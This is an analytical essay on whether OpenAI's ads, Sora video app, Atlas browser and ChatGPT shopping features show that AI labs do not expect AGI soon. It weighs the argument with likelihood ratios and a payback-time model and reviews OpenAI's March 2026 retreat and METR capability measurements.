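# Do advertising, shopping and consumer products show that AI labs do not expect AGI soon?

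## The argument and how to weigh it

The few companies that train the most capable AI models are often called labs. The best known are OpenAI (which makes the chatbot ChatGPT), Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of their leaders have said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may be only a few years away. Definitions vary, but AGI here means AI that matches people across all or nearly all cognitive work. In 2025 and 2026 OpenAI launched a video app, a web browser, shopping inside ChatGPT and advertising, and it began work on a hardware device. Critics argue that a company that expected AGI within a few years would not bother with such things, so they conclude that OpenAI does not expect AGI that soon.

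The argument came up at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, a few days after OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT. The technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz was interviewing Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind. As Kantrowitz (2026) recounts in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, he passed on a joke from social media: "these people are nowhere close to AGI if the business model is advertising." Hassabis replied, "I think those are tells," meaning signs that give away what someone really believes. Referring to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and others who claim that AGI is around the corner, he asked, "why would you bother with ads then?" He called this a reasonable question to ask but didn't call it proof.

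Hassabis was talking about a competitor, and his own company gets most of its money from advertising. He said Google had no current plans for ads in its Gemini chatbot app, because people need to trust an assistant that works for them. In the fuller transcript, *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, Kantrowitz pressed him on a report that Google had told advertisers to expect ads in Gemini during 2026. "We have no current plans," Hassabis answered. "That's all I can say."

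He gave a second explanation that week. Axios' *DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads* (2026) reports him saying that there is nothing wrong with ads, which paid for much of the consumer internet. Tom's Guide reports that he also said maybe OpenAI feels it needs to make more revenue. A lab can easily need money without doubting that AGI is near. OpenAI did need money, and NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) cites internal documents that projected a loss of $14 billion for the year.

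### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the reasoning behind the joke runs like this:

1. A lab that expects AGI soon will put its scarce staff, compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI models) and management attention into reaching it.
2. AGI will make ordinary consumer revenue unimportant to the lab.
3. The lab builds consumer businesses anyway.
4. So the lab does not expect AGI soon.

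"Soon" has to be defined in years. A timeline is a person's or company's estimate of when AGI will arrive. Here, a short timeline means within about three years, and a long one means ten or more years away. Many forecasts can fall between the two. At Davos, Hassabis gave one of five to ten years, which he had cut to two or three by October, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*. A lab that expects AGI in six or seven years has good reason to build a consumer business in the meantime, so showing that a lab lacks a short timeline would not show that it has a long one.

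The argument claims to find a revealed belief, which is a belief inferred from what someone does, especially with money, rather than from what they say. This is appealing because lab executives have reasons to talk up their technology to investors and recruits, and spending is harder to fake than talk. But an action reveals a belief only if the person would have acted differently without that belief, and each of the argument's premises has a weakness on this point.

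Consumer products may help to pay for the AGI effort, whereas the premise assumes that they use up resources it needs. *If the Superintelligence were near fallacy*, a LessWrong essay that answers arguments of this type, makes the case at length. It discusses superintelligence, meaning AI that goes well beyond human ability, but the reasoning carries over to AGI. The essay estimates that training costs for the best models rise tenfold every two years, too fast for a lab to cover them from its own revenue without losing to a rival that accepts bigger losses. In the essay's account, the lab therefore has to raise capital from investors, who look at revenue and largely ignore capabilities, so it must promise them a familiar kind of income, such as ads or a cut of online sales, and then deliver it. The lab needs this income to reach superintelligence, even though the income will mean nothing afterwards.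 The essay puts the cost of the products themselves at perhaps a couple of hundred engineers, whom the lab can pay in shares.

The author concedes that much of this is unsourced inference, but it is a coherent account of why a lab with short timelines might sell ads. It works better for staff than for compute. Most people who build a checkout page would not otherwise be designing training runs, and a lab can hire more of them, but a chip generating a user's video cannot train a model during that hour. So the premise has more force against products that use a lot of compute than against products that only need programmers. Competition between labs does not settle the matter, because a lab in a race loses more from each diverted chip but also gains more from each extra dollar.

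The idea that AGI would make ordinary revenue unimportant has a history in the industry. AI Now Institute (2024), a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, describes how AI firms, especially OpenAI, spread the story that they could put off finding a business model because their technology would become powerful enough to work out how to make money. Someone who believed this literally would see little reason to set up an advertising department.

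Whether the premise is true depends largely on how AGI is defined. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that he meant a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, including those that produced general relativity or Picasso's paintings, as well as physical skills. OpenAI's charter, quoted by Franzen (2026) in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, instead defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that the company had reached AGI. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, also reports that paying ChatGPT customers would get the model within days. If Brockman is right by his own definition, subscription revenue still mattered after OpenAI reached that kind of AGI.

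One can fairly reply that Brockman has loosened the meaning of "AGI". When reporters asked whether the company was making a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) concludes that it has become a marketing term, a use Hassabis had objected to at Davos. But this reply weakens the critics' argument, which assumes that AGI means a system that could open up new sources of income far larger than subscriptions and ads. If an executive says that AGI is near but means something weaker, his company's ads are consistent with that claim.

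Even the demanding kind of AGI might leave a lab in need of customers. The LessWrong essay raises the possibility that superintelligence could become a commodity, which its author thinks people discuss too little. The author estimates that the best Chinese models are about six months behind the leaders, and that AI people can set up for themselves is about eighteen months behind. If several firms can sell much the same thing, competition pushes the price down, and a lab may have to make money from patents or its own science, with no guarantee of a smooth transition. A lab that took this seriously could expect AGI in two years and still want hundreds of millions of people regularly using its app.

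A lab can expect AGI soon and still build an ordinary business, because it need not be certain of its forecast. If it gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving within three years, it has a 30% chance of needing that business in year four. The business is then a hedge, an investment that pays off if the lab's main expectation turns out wrong. Hassabis described a hedge in the Davos interview, saying his job was to make sure that Google would "win either way", by falling back on its existing businesses if an AI bubble burst and leading the field if it didn't. OpenAI had to build the kind of fallback that Google already owned. On this reading, the same attitude to risk explains why OpenAI has ads and Google's chatbot, for the moment, has none.

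Dates also matter, because a product shows, at most, what the people in charge believed when they approved it, which may be a year or more before the public sees it. The LessWrong author makes this point about OpenAI, saying that most of its consumer projects began when the path to superintelligence looked less clear than it did by the time of writing. It is also somewhat unclear whose belief a product reflects, since a chief executive, a head of research and a head of advertising at the same company can expect AGI at different times.

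### What the lab believes and what is true

"OpenAI does not expect AGI soon" and "AGI is far off" are separate claims that need separate evidence. The computer scientist Cal Newport came close to inferring the second from the first in *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?*, which took OpenAI's video app as a sign that the company had found its technology less powerful than it hoped.

Hassabis's reasons for thinking AGI was some years away had nothing to do with ads. He told Kantrowitz that AI probably needed one or two more big breakthroughs, in areas such as continual learning (the ability to keep learning after training ends), memory and long-term planning. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field who was also at Davos, went further and argued that large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence (Fortune, 2026). Both arguments are about the technology, so readers can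 check them against what new models do, whether or not OpenAI sells ads.

A lab's belief is some evidence about the technology, because the lab can see unreleased models that outsiders can't. The strength of that evidence depends on how well labs forecast. They could be wrong in either direction, and the whole industry could be wrong together.

### Likelihood ratios

Under Bayes' rule, how far a product launch should change someone's beliefs depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the launch if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. Multiplying the odds they gave the first hypothesis beforehand by this ratio gives the odds they should give it afterwards.

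Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer thinks a lab is equally likely to have short or long timelines, ignoring anything in between. The observer thinks a lab would start selling ads with probability 0.8 if it had long timelines and 0.6 if it had short ones, since it would have bills to pay either way. The ratio is 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.3, so the ads support the critics only weakly, even though 0.8 is high. Seeing them should raise the observer's belief in long timelines from 50% to 57%.

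Suppose instead that a lab with long timelines would sell ads with probability 0.5 and a lab with short ones with probability 0.1. The ratio is 5, and seeing ads raises belief in long timelines from 50% to 83%. A long-timeline lab is less likely to sell ads than in the earlier case, yet the ads are much stronger evidence because a short-timeline lab would so rarely sell them. If Hassabis's question "Why would you bother?" has any force, it is as a claim that the probability of a short-timeline lab selling ads is close to zero. A decent answer to the question raises that probability.

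These probabilities can't be measured, because there are only a few labs, their leaders' private timelines are not on record, and no one has a sample of short-timeline companies to check how many sold ads. The figures are useful for showing where two people disagree. Both usually agree that a lab with long timelines would want consumer revenue, but they disagree about what a lab with short timelines would do.

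The same arithmetic shows that ads are weaker evidence about AGI itself than about a lab's beliefs, because labs can be wrong. If, to invent another number, labs are right 70% of the time, then 70% of them have long timelines when AGI is far off, and 70% have short timelines when it is near. In the case where ads raised the probability that the lab has long timelines to 83%, they raise the probability that AGI is far off to only 63%. In the weaker case, where the first probability rose to 57%, the second rises to 53%, which is too small a change to matter much.

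Critics seldom rely on a single product. The LessWrong essay opens with a long list of things that people say a lab close to superintelligence would not do, including selling ads, taking referral fees from online shops, allowing adult content, buying the device start-up io and spending compute on a video app. These products are not independent evidence. If a single decision to become a consumer company, or a single shortage of cash, lies behind all of them, then someone who has already taken account of the ads learns little more from the shopping fees. Treating them as independent would greatly overstate their combined weight, since three independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 5, would multiply to 125 and move someone from even odds to above 99%. The list also omits evidence on the other side. OpenAI trained Astra in the largest training run in its history, on more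 than 100,000 of the specialised processors known as GPUs, and a fair assessment of what the company's spending reveals about its beliefs has to include that too.

If launching a product counts in favour of long timelines, then not launching it, or dropping it later, has to count against them. An observer who would move toward long timelines whatever the lab did has made up their mind in advance. In the example with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, seeing a lab sell ads raises the observer's belief in long timelines from 50% to 57%, and seeing it not sell ads should lower that belief to 33%. The observer gives ads a 70% chance of appearing, and the average of 57% and 33%, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is the original 50%.

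The LessWrong author accuses AI sceptics of this fault. When a lab hires people, they conclude that its AI does not work, since a working AI would do the jobs itself. When the lab cuts costs, they conclude that it is losing money and so, again, that its AI does not work. The accusation is a little unfair, because different sceptics may be making the two arguments. Still, anyone who treated the launch of an app as evidence of a lab's expectations should also explain what its closure shows. The launch and the closure need not be equally strong evidence. A lab may drop a product because it wants the chips for research, which is roughly what one would expect under short timelines, or because nobody used it, which would happen under any timeline and so is very weak evidence.

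### Payback time

The main thing that would make a launch very unlikely under short timelines is a long payback time, the time a project takes to earn back its cost. A lab that expects AGI in three years can sensibly start a business that earns back its cost within a year, but it would be odd for the same lab to invest in a project that won't do so until year seven.

A small model makes this exact. Let *h* be the chance, in any given year, that AGI arrives and makes the project's income irrelevant. The income of year *t* is worth having only if that has not happened in any of the years up to then, and the probability of this is (1 − *h*) multiplied by itself *t* times. So a project that costs *C* at the start and earns *R*ₜ in year *t* has an expected gain of

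−*C* + Σ *R*ₜ (1 − *h*)ᵗ

where the sum runs over the years in which the project earns anything.

The table compares two invented projects. Project A costs 1 unit and earns 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 2.5 in its first four years, so it pays for itself early in the second. Project B costs 6.5 units and earns nothing for two years, then 3 a year from year 3 to year 7, so it pays for itself early in the fifth. For three values of *h*, the table gives the expected gain from each project and the time by which AGI has a 50% chance of having arrived.

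| Yearly chance *h* | AGI as likely as not within | Gain from A | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 13½ years | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| 20% | about 3 years | 2.7 | −1.3 |
| 50% | 1 year | 0.1 | −5.8 |

When *h* is 5%, the two projects are worth almost the same, and a lab with long timelines would take on both. At 50%, a more extreme view than nearly anyone at a lab has expressed, A still makes a small profit, while B loses most of the money invested in it. B stops being worthwhile once *h* passes about 16%, which corresponds to even odds of AGI within about four years, while A remains worthwhile until *h* reaches about 52%.

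A lab would therefore launch A whether its timelines were short or long, so the launch has a likelihood ratio near 1. Only a slow project like B helps distinguish a lab with short timelines from one with long timelines. Neither the size of a business nor the date its income peaks is a good guide to which kind of project it is. OpenAI's advertising forecasts, reported by The Information, rise from $2.4 billion in 2026 to $102 billion in 2030. If timelines are short, most of that money would come after AGI. But if the ads cost little to set up and cover the outlay within a year or so, the 2026 income would be reason enough to launch them, even for a lab that did not expect to collect the 2030 income.

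The model omits some important factors. It treats a unit of income as equally valuable whenever it arrives. For a lab that would go under if AGI were late, income in a world of late AGI is worth much more than the model allows. Such a lab might accept B's expected loss of 1.3 at *h* = 20% as insurance, but a loss of 5.8 on an outlay of 6.5 would be hard to justify that way. Early income can also buy compute and bring AGI closer, which makes quick projects more attractive to a lab with short timelines than the table shows.

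The quantity *h* combines the chance that AGI arrives with the chance that AGI makes the income irrelevant, and a lab could think the first is very high and the second quite low. Such a lab would expect people to still want a pocket device or an account with saved payment details after AGI, perhaps more than before. For that lab, *h* is small and Project B is a good investment, even if AGI is two years away. A slow and expensive project is therefore good evidence that a lab expects its customers to matter for a long time, but inferring a long timeline from it also requires assuming that AGI would make those customers stop mattering.

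## OpenAI's Sora app and Atlas browser

OpenAI's run of consumer launches began on 30 September 2025 with Sora, an iPhone app for making and watching short AI-generated videos. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), users could describe a scene to get a video with sound, remix other people's videos and scroll through a feed of them. Anyone who recorded a short clip of their face and voice could also appear in the videos. The app was invitation-only, starting in the United States and Canada, and was free at first. Meta had released a similar feed, called Vibes, a week earlier, as O'Brien reported in *OpenAI says it's worried about 'doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and … sloptimized feeds'* (2025).

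In October, OpenAI also announced Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in. It could act as an agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks, by clicking through websites for the user. The same month, Altman announced a plan to let ChatGPT write erotica for age-verified adults. He did so amid reports that people were spending less time on ChatGPT, according to Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means*.

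### Newport's argument

In an essay published that month, Newport contrasted Sora and the erotica plan with recent statements by the industry's leaders. Altman had compared the release of GPT-5 to the first atomic bomb test. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said, in Newport's paraphrase, that AI might soon automate half of white-collar jobs. Newport also cited *Moore's Law for Everything*, a 2021 essay in which Altman predicted that software would do more and more of people's work and that power would shift from labour to capital.

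Newport argued that a company that still believed this would not be trying "to make a quick buck selling ads" beside fake videos of historical figures wrestling, or considering erotica. He concluded that OpenAI had spent tens of billions of dollars expecting to build the most important invention of modern times, then realised that the result "isn't powerful enough on its own to deliver a new world all at once."

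Newport also doubted that Sora could cover its costs. OpenAI has to use compute to generate every video, whereas TikTok's users film their own, so TikTok can stay free and even pay its creators. But he thought it "somewhat beside the point" whether the app lasted, and cared more that OpenAI had released it at all.

Some of the details are weak. Sora launched without ads, and OpenAI's launch post said its "only current plan" for income was to let users pay for extra videos when demand exceeded compute. Newport was guessing that a video feed would eventually carry ads, which was a fair guess given that OpenAI announced ads in ChatGPT three months later. Amodei's forecast isn't evidence of what Altman believed, since Amodei runs a different company.

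A bigger problem is that Newport's test only works on people who expect AGI to transform the economy suddenly, and Altman said soon after the launch that he didn't. In the a16z podcast interview *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, he predicted that AGI would come, "go whooshing by" and change the world much less than one would think it should. He also expected AI to be making important scientific discoveries within two years. A person can hold both views and offer a video app without contradicting himself. Newport could fairly answer that this was a retreat from talk of atomic bombs. But Altman had lowered his estimate of how much AGI would change society, and that doesn't show when he expected it to arrive.

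### Altman's reasons for building Sora

Around the time of the launch, Altman answered critics on X who brought up the enormous sums he wanted for building AI that could help treat cancer. He said OpenAI was "focused on AGI with almost all of our research effort," according to the Ukrainian outlet Mezha. He added that it was nice to show people new products along the way and "hopefully make some money given all that compute need."

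In the a16z interview, co-host Erik Torenberg asked Altman which of OpenAI's projects were steps toward AGI and which were hedges. Altman did not call any of them a hedge. He conceded that Sora didn't look relevant to AGI, but he bet that world models would matter more for AGI than people think. A world model is an AI system that has learned to predict what will happen next in an environment, including the effects of an action. OpenAI's launch post says that when a basketball player misses a shot in a Sora 2 video, the ball bounces off the backboard, whereas in videos from earlier models it might jump to the hoop anyway. A robot would need predictions of this kind to act sensibly in a room.

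Altman also argued that society and the technology have to develop together, so people should see what video models can do before convincing fakes are everywhere. He said OpenAI wouldn't devote a large share of its compute to Sora, though his other host, Ben Horowitz, remarked that the amount would still be large in absolute terms. When chips run short, Altman said, "we almost always prioritize giving the GPUs to research."

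Outsiders can check little of this because OpenAI doesn't publish how it divides its chips or its researchers' time. The phrase "almost all of our research effort" also covers only researchers, so a company could honestly say it while most of its staff worked on shopping and video.

The credits at the end of the launch post are one of the few sources on the team's size. They list 26 people under research and 47 under product, with one name in both groups. That is a small team, even with the lawyers, marketers and safety staff credited separately, and it is consistent with the LessWrong essay's guess that OpenAI's consumer products together occupy perhaps a couple of hundred engineers. Still, some of the 26 people under research know how to train large models, and they would be harder to replace than app developers.

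Altman volunteered an exception to the claim that research comes first. When a new feature goes viral, he said, OpenAI temporarily moves some chips away from research. Sora went viral. Altman described people making joke videos for their group chats, some of them hundreds of times a day, and said the videos were so expensive to produce that OpenAI would probably have to charge for each one. Sora was therefore the sort of product that would take chips from research, but outsiders can't tell how many it took or for how long without figures from OpenAI.

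His claim about money is easier to check, and it held up poorly for Sora. The app started out free, and in March 2026 Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* counted it among OpenAI's unprofitable products. A lab that expects AGI soon could still have reason to build a product that earns money quickly, but Sora never became one.

The remaining reason, developing world models, is a good one for training a video model but a much weaker one for running a social network. OpenAI could have built Sora 2 and studied how well it simulates physics without adding a feed. Altman did say that releasing ChatGPT had helped the company build better models, and Sora's users might have helped in the same way by finding scenes that the model got wrong. Outsiders cannot measure how much they helped.

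### Rival explanations

People who follow OpenAI have suggested several other motives for Sora and Atlas, and each leads one to expect something different.

A browser that acts for its users produces records of an agent succeeding and failing on real websites, which a lab could use to train better agents. If OpenAI wanted Atlas for this training data, we should expect it to keep the browser running even if it makes no money, and to build the browser into its main agent products. This motive explains Sora less well, because most of what Sora's users produced was the model's own output.

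Perhaps OpenAI was short of researchers but not of developers, so building apps took nothing away from its work on AGI. If so, we would expect OpenAI to favour products that need plenty of ordinary software work but little compute or research talent. Atlas fits, since a browser can run on models the company already has, but Sora needed its own model and researchers and a great many chips.

Staff morale may have played some part, because engineers like to see people use what they make. The Sora team wrote that they "had a blast" putting themselves into videos, and OpenAI opened the app to all its employees a week before releasing it to the public. Products that exist to keep staff happy should be small and easy to abandon. A lab has to keep its staff happy whatever its timeline, so we can infer almost nothing from this motive about when OpenAI expected AGI.

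Another explanation is that OpenAI has a more ambitious plan to build an "everything app", in which people would chat, shop, browse, watch and work. On this view, investors value the company so highly that it can justify the price only by taking over several existing industries. If this is right, we would expect OpenAI to keep adding services, combine them and accept losses for years. That would be stronger evidence against short timelines than Sora alone, because such an app would take a long time to pay back its cost.

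The explanation closest to Newport's is that progress had stalled and OpenAI turned to products it could make with its existing AI. If so, its new models should improve more slowly, and chips should move from research to products. OpenAI would also have little reason to shut down a popular app to free compute for the next generation of AI.

### The retreat of March 2026

In mid-March 2026 Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, told employees that the company was pausing all "side quests" to focus on coding and business users, Axios reports. Understanding AI's *OpenAI is shutting down Sora, its AI video app* quotes her as saying, "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests." On 24 March OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora (AP, 2026), and the app stopped working a month later. Also on 24 March, the company cut back Instant Checkout, its feature for buying things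 inside ChatGPT, and later that week it shelved the erotica plan.

Atlas survived in another form. OpenAI told employees that it would combine the browser with ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in a desktop "superapp", according to a news report quoted by Parekh in *AI*. One would expect roughly this if OpenAI wanted Atlas for training agents or as part of an everything app.

Newport's doubts about the cost of video had proved right within six months. But if the launch was evidence of low expectations, the closure must be some evidence of higher ones, even though Newport thought it didn't matter whether Sora survived. Altman's stated reason for closing the app also suggests higher expectations. Boing Boing's *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator* quotes him as saying that OpenAI needed to concentrate its compute and product capacity on the next generation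 of "automated researchers and companies."

Brockman explained the decision more fully in an April interview with Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. He said that OpenAI had settled the debate over how far text models could go: "it is going to go to AGI." By his definition, which allows for AI that is much better at some tasks than others, he thought the company was "70-80% there" and would have AGI within a couple of years. He said its two priorities were a personal assistant and an AI that can solve hard problems, and that it didn't have enough compute even for those. He described Sora's models as "a different branch of the tech tree" that OpenAI could not also pursue. The company kept ChatGPT's image generation, which uses the same architecture as its text models.

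Altman defended Sora in October by betting that world models would be important for AGI, but by April Brockman was describing text models as the way there and video research as part of a robotics programme. The two accounts are only partly compatible. When OpenAI announced the closure, it said that the Sora team would continue "world simulation research to advance robotics" (quoted in AI World's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora*, 2026). Because the research continued after the app closed, Altman's argument holds up better for the model than for the social network he attached to it.

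OpenAI also had reasons to retreat that had nothing to do with AGI. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company wanted to move resources to more profitable work. Axios points to complaints from celebrities' estates about unauthorised videos and to competition from Anthropic, which had won over developers with its coding tools and was now attracting other customers. In testing the erotica feature, OpenAI had struggled to remove references to bestiality and incest. Shelving a text feature would not have freed many chips, so legal and reputational risk explains that decision better than a change in OpenAI's AGI timeline. Gus Hurwitz, a specialist in technology law at the University of Pennsylvania, told Axios that it looked like "simply a pure business decision" and that a company shouldn't alarm potential investors when it is preparing to list its shares,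 as OpenAI was.

Closing Sora lost OpenAI a planned $1 billion investment from Disney, which was part of a partnership over the app, according to press reports collected in *Discontinuing Sora* (Tsai, 2026). That loss makes the closure stronger evidence of what OpenAI believes, although OpenAI had announced $110 billion of new investment the month before. The new name that Altman gave to Simo's organisation, "AGI Deployment", is weaker evidence, because he could have chosen it whatever he believed about AGI.

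The projects OpenAI kept help to distinguish between these explanations. If its leaders had come to expect AGI sooner, they should first have dropped the projects that would take longest to pay for themselves. Yet OpenAI kept its hardware device, which Axios reports would not ship before February 2027, and continued testing ads. It dropped a video app that used a lot of compute and an erotica feature that risked lawsuits. A company short of chips and worried about lawsuits would have made much the same cuts regardless of when it expected AGI.

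The turn to coding is also ambiguous. Brockman admitted to Kantrowitz that OpenAI had fallen behind in making its coding tools work on real companies' messy software, and business customers were paying for such tools. A lab would also use coding agents to automate its own research. OpenAI therefore had good reason to choose coding whether it expected AGI in two years or just wanted more customers that year. In July Altman said that OpenAI had made the same kind of choice before, giving up robotics when it started on GPT-3, according to *奥尔特曼最新访谈*, a Chinese summary of the interview (茄子, 2026). A company that regularly drops good projects for better ones can do so without changing its AGI forecast.

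The closure is thus weak evidence for short timelines. To use invented numbers, an observer who had treated the launch as 2 to 1 evidence for long timelines might treat the closure as 1.3 to 1 evidence for short ones. Together they would still favour long timelines by about 1.5 to 1. The closure is stronger evidence against the idea that research had stalled, because OpenAI's leaders said they had too few chips for all their promising uses. That evidence is also limited, since a company might close a loss-making app even if its research had stalled.

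### Progress since Newport's essay

Newport's inference from OpenAI's behaviour to the state of its technology is easier to test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour on METR's tasks, most of which involve software. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. That is between four and five doublings in twenty months, and the paper estimates that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. If OpenAI had turned to video because language models were reaching their limits, progress should have slowed over the following year, but on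 these tasks it didn't.

The exact number of hours is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to account for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Such an error would shift the early and late horizons together and leave the growth rate roughly unchanged.

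The evidence supports Newport better on work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that real work is harder for AI than METR's tasks imply. He extrapolated from METR's results the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, and compared it with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The extrapolated length was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

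Newport's claim, taken literally, was only that the technology of October 2025 could not remake the economy immediately, and Altman never disputed that. Altman told a16z that OpenAI would not be building infrastructure so aggressively "if all we had was today's model." He was betting on models a year or two ahead, which he said the company could already foresee. Newport judged that bet by the models OpenAI had already released, which were weak evidence of whether it would succeed.

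The bet looks better now. METR also studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), it concluded that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025, the month of Newport's essay, as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase. Readers can't examine much of the basis for this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

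Newport has not changed his mind about the technology. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) wrote that researchers were still "many, many key technical innovations away" from superintelligence and that enlarging language models would not be nearly enough. He dismissed the idea of AI improving itself as a trope that futurists had been peddling since the 1960s. METR's findings at Anthropic, published two months later, are a reason to take the idea more seriously than he did, although doubling the speed of research is still far from runaway self-improvement.

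Newport has changed his account of what the labs believe. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as acting "outside market interest", probably because of a Silicon Valley ideology of salvation through technology. He thought they could stop work on their most dangerous agents with almost no effect on projected revenue. The next day, he wrote that the more he talked to sources connected to the companies, the more he believed a commitment to futurist ideas was behind much of the companies' irresponsible behaviour. He also wished the companies would concentrate on making useful products.

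Later that month, Newport (2026) wrote in *It's Time to Investigate the AI Labs* that the labs had "long embraced" messianic thinking about superintelligence. This is hard to reconcile with his essay on Sora a year earlier, where he took the app as a sign that OpenAI no longer believed its technology would transform the world. Either the company lost that belief and recovered it within a year, or its leaders held it all along and launched a video app anyway. The second possibility is simpler and fits better with "long embraced". If so, Newport was wrong to infer from Sora that they had stopped believing, though they could still have expected superintelligence to take more than three years.

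## Shopping and payments in ChatGPT

The day before it released the Sora app, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people in the United States buy things without leaving ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), someone could ask for running shoes under $100, look through products ChatGPT found around the web, and tap "Buy" on any whose seller supported the feature. They then confirmed the order, delivery address and card. At first, only Etsy sellers took part and each purchase could contain only one item. More than a million shops on the e-commerce platform Shopify were due to follow.

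ChatGPT sent the seller the order details, and the seller accepted or declined the order, charged the customer through its usual payment company, shipped the goods and handled returns. ChatGPT and the seller communicated using the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a technical standard that OpenAI developed with the payments company Stripe and published for anyone to use. The payment was sent as an encrypted token that worked only for a particular seller and amount. A seller that already used Stripe could join by adding as little as one line of code. The standard also works with other chatbots and payment processors, according to Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT* (2025).

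OpenAI charged sellers what it called a "small fee" on each completed purchase and charged shoppers nothing extra. The Information, citing a Shopify spokesperson, later reported that the fee was 4% for Shopify merchants, on top of Shopify's own charges, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Merchants to Pay 4% Fee on ChatGPT Checkout Sales*. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot charged nothing for the time being, according to Retail Brew's *Shopify merchants have to pay an additional 4% fee* (2026). InternetRetailing's *Shopify merchants face 4% OpenAI fee on ChatGPT sales, reports The Information* (2026) explains that merchants could also turn off ChatGPT's checkout and still appear in its answers with a link to their own site.

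At a 4% fee, OpenAI earns $2 on a $50 order. To cover the $14 billion loss that its internal documents projected for 2026, it would have needed $350 billion of sales, or $500 a year from each of the 700 million people who then used ChatGPT every week. At least half of them must have lived outside the United States and so couldn't use the feature. The reply that consumer products pay for the AGI effort is therefore weak in this case. Instant Checkout might have covered its own modest costs, but it was never likely to fund many chips in its first few years.

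### The Walmart trial and the turn to product discovery

Walmart (2025) announced in October that its customers would be able to buy through Instant Checkout. Its chief executive, Doug McMillon, said that online shopping had for years meant a search bar and a long list of results, and that this was about to change. The trial began in November with about 200,000 products, according to *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (Albu, 2026). People completed purchases inside ChatGPT about a third as often as when they clicked through to Walmart's website.

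Daniel Danker, who oversees product and design at Walmart, thought the biggest problem was that shoppers had to buy each item separately. He told WIRED, as quoted in Briefly's *Why Walmart and OpenAI Are Shaking Up Their Agentic Shopping Deal*, that they worried about receiving five boxes when they wanted one. If he was right, the trial suffered mainly from the lack of a shopping basket, which OpenAI had already promised to add, so it is poor evidence about how capable ChatGPT's models were.

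The comparison was also not a controlled experiment, because the products Walmart sold inside the chat were different from those it sold only through links. People who click through to a shop have already shown some interest in buying, which would raise the website's figure if Walmart counted only them. Walmart also has its own reasons to prefer its website. A threefold gap is large enough that some of it is probably real, but its exact size is unreliable.

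Walmart replaced the trial with its own shopping assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT. Customers log in to their Walmart accounts, their baskets sync with Walmart's website and app, and they pay through Walmart's system. Walmart planned to put Sparky in Gemini the following month and was talking to Anthropic about adding it to Claude.

OpenAI gave up on its checkout in the same month, during the wider retreat in which it closed Sora, and decided to have merchants take payment in their own apps within ChatGPT. The Information had reported the change earlier in March without giving a reason, according to the full WIRED article. The cosmetics retailer Sephora was launching a ChatGPT app that would start with recommendations and a loyalty programme, with checkout planned for later, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026). OpenAI itself focused on product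 discovery (helping people find and compare things to buy), and by March it had redesigned that part of ChatGPT.

OpenAI extended this work to merchants on 10 November 2026. Its *Introducing Businesses in ChatGPT* describes a Business Hub, where companies can claim a profile, correct their information and see how people engage with them in ChatGPT. Verified companies can also update their catalogues, prices and stock, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026). A separate tool, Business Agents, lets some American online businesses use an AI agent to answer customers' questions. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *OpenAI Launches Businesses In ChatGPT, Letting Companies Claim Profiles* that both tools were free at launch. In return, OpenAI gets better product information and a list of businesses that might later buy ads.

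### ChatGPT Wallet

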